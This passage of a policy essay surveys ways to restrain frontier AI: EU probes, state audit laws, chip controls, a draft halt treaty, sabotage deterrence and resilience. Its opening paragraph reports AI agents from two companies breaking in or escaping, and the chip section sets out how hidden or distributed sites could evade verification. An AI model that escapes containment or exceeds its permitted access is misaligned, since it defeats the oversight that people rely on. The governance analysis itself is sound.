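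The Commission has started to use these powers, though slowly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited anonymous sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. The law exempts some research, but the sources said the break-ins might count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

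US states have gone further than the federal government in regulating frontier AI. In July 2026 Illinois became the third state to regulate it, after California and New York. Legislators modelled the Illinois law on the other two (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It requires an independent audit of developers' safety practices every year (Edinger 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*) and applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue (CBS News, *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*).

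| Rule | Who it covers | Penalty | Who lies outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | None | Everyone else, including all Chinese developers |
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, restriction or recall | Developers with no business in Europe |
| Illinois audit law | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Its Californian model allows fines of up to $1 million per violation | Smaller developers and anyone beyond the reach of American courts |

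Congress has not yet passed a comparable federal law. The leading bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 exceeded that threshold, but GPT-5 did not, and Kimi K2.5 was trained with about a seventeenth of that amount. The sponsors first meant to stop states from adding their own obligations. In November one of them proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

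These rules help leaders who are willing to be careful. An outside auditor can show a leader a danger he has missed (premise 3), and a chief executive who wants to stop can tell his investors that the law leaves him no choice (premise 5). The rules do much less to deter a company that has decided to win, and criminals and hostile governments don't submit to audits. A developer with yearly sales of $50 billion would risk a European fine of at most $1.5 billion, which is small for a business that might be worth a trillion. Recalling a model takes it off the European market but leaves the weights with the developer and anyone who has already downloaded them.

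### Controlling chips

It is easier for a rogue actor to ignore a law than to do without chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Some proposals would extend such controls worldwide and require a licence for large training runs.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well such controls could work. An inspector must make sure that monitored chips do nothing forbidden, that new chips go only to monitored sites, and that nobody has hidden any existing ones. Monitored chips are the easiest to deal with, because an inspector who isn't satisfied can have the power cut off. New chips are also manageable, because the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of those chips, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten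 think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today.

Hidden chips are much harder to find. Epoch AI has located sites holding about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies should be able to find more. Epoch also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. But Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Even 300,000 would fill 30 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

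Satellites can reliably identify data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, largely by their cooling equipment. Ten megawatts is enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and at 100 kilowatts, a data centre's power use no longer distinguishes it from its neighbours.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by MIRI's governance researchers, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. The table shows how quickly hidden sites of different sizes could reach the 10²⁴ limit, assuming the same practical chip speed as before.

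| H100 chips | Approximate power | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Chance of detection from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kilowatts | 5 years | Very low, but the draft permits this many |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | 9 months | Low, since power use looks ordinary |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 1 month | Uncertain |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 days | High |

A cheat with 1,000 chips, which would cost about $31 million, could therefore break the ban within a month in a building that satellites might miss. This would not by itself produce a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low, and developers have already trained many models above it. But inspectors would have to find all sites with between 16 and 10,000 chips by other means, such as sales records, building permits, informants and whistleblowers. Smaller sites leave fewer records and employ fewer people who might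 talk.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals, including a 2025 report by Harack and colleagues at Oxford, and found that most of their detail concerns chips already under control. None of the eight addresses the size at which its detection methods would stop working.

A state could also hide a large data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that underwater or otherwise hidden data centres would be hard to find with inspections and aerial images if their operators kept the secret well. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements*, estimate that 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 megawatts, and think a state might be able to generate electricity covertly. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could in principle conceal a working underwater site of that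 size. But satellite monitoring of cable-laying ships and the few yards able to build the pressure vessels would probably reveal its construction. Large training runs also need constant repairs, which are extremely difficult underwater. A cheating state would therefore probably choose an easier hiding place.

Detection will get harder as the compute needed for a given capability falls. If it falls threefold a year, the slowest of the earlier estimates, a run that now needs a 10-megawatt site would fit into a 100-kilowatt one in a little over four years. At sixfold a year, it would take about two and a half. Single innovations can speed this up, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own. They would therefore also restrict research into better AI algorithms, along with research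 that makes cheating easier. For the second kind, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of methods for training one model across many scattered sites, which would let someone link dozens of clusters each small enough to escape inspection.

Chip controls address premise 6 directly because they work even on people who refuse to cooperate. They work best against a gang or small country that doesn't yet have chips, and worst against a major power that already has them or can make its own. Countries outside a treaty also limit how long a pause can last. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that if America and China paused together, the next country would catch up within a couple of years unless they enforced the pause globally.

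### What control would cost

Restricting research would require monitoring researchers. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and they propose checking on these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. This is a small group, but its members would lose some freedom to work and publish for what could be decades. If research continued and ordinary home computers became powerful enough to be dangerous, governments might want to monitor those too, which Scher and colleagues say would be wrong even if it worked.

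Their treaty would also concentrate power. The United States and China would be the first members of its executive council and could pressure countries that had no vote there. Scher and colleagues reply that a private race is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This is a good answer if superintelligence is close, but if it is far off or impossible, the world would have created an intrusive authority for very little benefit.

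Existing companies would gain an advantage under the draft, because people could go on using current models but nobody could train a new one above 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI's GPT-5 used about 66 times that much, so a newcomer could not legally match it by the same means. Milder rules also favour large firms, which can more easily bear the cost of an audit. Illinois exempts smaller companies, which protects start-ups but could let a reckless one avoid the rules. The tech industry's trade group argues that conflicting state laws would hurt start-ups too, and estimates that overriding them would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that this estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI.

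The largest drawback of a halt might be the delay in AI's benefits. Suppose, very optimistically, that a safe superintelligence would immediately prevent all of the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur each day. Each year of delay would then mean 62 million preventable deaths. A 10% risk of extinction amounts to 800 million deaths on average, so a halt that removed this risk completely would be justified for up to 13 years. For a 1% risk, the limit would be 16 months. A much longer halt would be justified if we count future generations or doubt that superintelligence could prevent so many deaths. Either way, a halt of several decades needs a stronger justification than one of a few years.

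### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang propose a way to restrain states without a treaty. If one state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if those fail, perhaps by bombing the data centres. Each state expects this and so doesn't try. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the major powers.

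The threat gives a waiting player something he lacks in Tan's model, a way to stop his rival's launch. Suppose that sabotage succeeds with probability s. By an extension of Tan's formula, a player then races once the prize is worth more than

I / ((1 − s) × p).

In the running example, sabotage that works half the time raises the threshold from 12.5 to 25, and sabotage that works 90% of the time raises it to 125. To reach 512.5, where the players together break even, it would have to work nearly 98% of the time. (This leaves out the cost of any war, which would make both sides more cautious.)

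A state that plans sabotage also needs to know when to act. Satellites can show the size of a data centre but not what is running inside it, and a breakthrough in algorithms might not be visible at all. Rivals learn of a hidden model only after a delay, which can tempt firms to cheat on an agreed pace and could also make sabotage come too late.

False alarms are just as dangerous. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a rival is making a bid for dominance, and that intelligence agencies detect 90% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. The chance that any given alarm is real is then only about one in three. A state that attacked after every alarm would hit a harmless project about twice as often as a real bid.

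An attack could also start a war. A nuclear power might not accept the bombing of its data centres, especially if they also ran its banks and hospitals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building data centres far from cities, agreeing in advance which projects are acceptable, and using inspections to reduce misunderstandings. These precautions would help, but they require much of the cooperation that the threat of sabotage was supposed to make unnecessary. States would also have a reason to bury or scatter their data centres. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued nuclear weapons in greater secrecy.

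Scher and colleagues would also allow countries to disrupt a rogue project, but only after trying diplomacy and sanctions, and under rules that the coalition's members have agreed on. This lowers the risk of a misunderstanding between members, though their agreement might make no difference to an outsider under attack.

Sabotage can restrain a state that refuses to stop, if the saboteur finds the project in time and the state doesn't retaliate disastrously. Deterrence adds little against a criminal group, because police can raid a group they have found, and a group that expects to stay hidden won't fear the threat.

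### Preparing for someone to succeed

Resilience means limiting the damage when prevention fails. Hospitals can keep offline copies of their records, companies that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous sequences, and governments can stockpile masks and vaccines. None of this requires anyone to identify the attacker or change his mind.

In Sotos's model, if 180,000 actors each have a one in a million chance per year of attacking, the chance of disaster reaches 50% after about four years. Defences that stopped nine in ten attempts would extend this to 39 years. Strong defences would also give careful leaders a better reason to stop (premise 4), because a rival who carried on would be less likely to kill them.

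Scher and colleagues doubt that defences could keep up with every threat a superintelligence might make possible. Attackers have an advantage with some weapons, perhaps including biological ones. Even where defenders would eventually win, they may fall behind at first. The objection is strongest for loss of control, because a system able to defeat all human opposition could also defeat the defences. It is weaker for attacks that use today's models, because stopping only half of those attacks would save many lives.

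### Racing ahead to guard against a rogue

Some people conclude that responsible developers must stay ahead so that they have the strongest AI when a rogue actor appears. Roussel and colleagues cite a Washington think tank, the American Enterprise Institute, which argued that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China." It pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment, shortly after a public call for a ban.

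The argument that careful developers should stay ahead has some force if the danger comes from having the strongest system, because they might need a powerful AI to contain someone else's. It is weaker if any system above a fixed level of capability is dangerous, since staying ahead does not take such a system away from anyone who already has one.

Racing must also add less risk than it prevents. Suppose racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe by itself, and having the strongest AI would let the responsible developers stop half of the catastrophes a rogue actor would otherwise cause. Racing is then safer than stopping only if the rogue actor would have more than an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe if they stopped. If racing carries a 20% risk, that chance would have to be more than 33%.

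Opponents reply that racing creates the danger it is meant to guard against. Tan calls racing to keep everyone safe the "saviour's trap". A rogue with little compute depends on copying or stealing from the leaders. Suppose he would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if the leaders stopped, but 25% if they raced and he copied them. With a 10% risk from racing itself and the other figures unchanged, the total risk would be about 21% if they raced and 10% if they stopped. A rival government may also see the race as a bid for dominance and speed up its own AI development.

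The reply is less convincing if the rogue actor is a major state with its own chips and researchers, because it could continue without copying anyone. Scher and colleagues agree that a pause by cautious actors alone would fail, but they conclude that the United States and China should enforce a halt on everyone, including each other. Such a halt depends on both governments fearing superintelligence more than losing the race. In their November 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues thought neither government was worried enough, and in September 2026 Trump rejected Amodei's much milder proposal for a slower pace.
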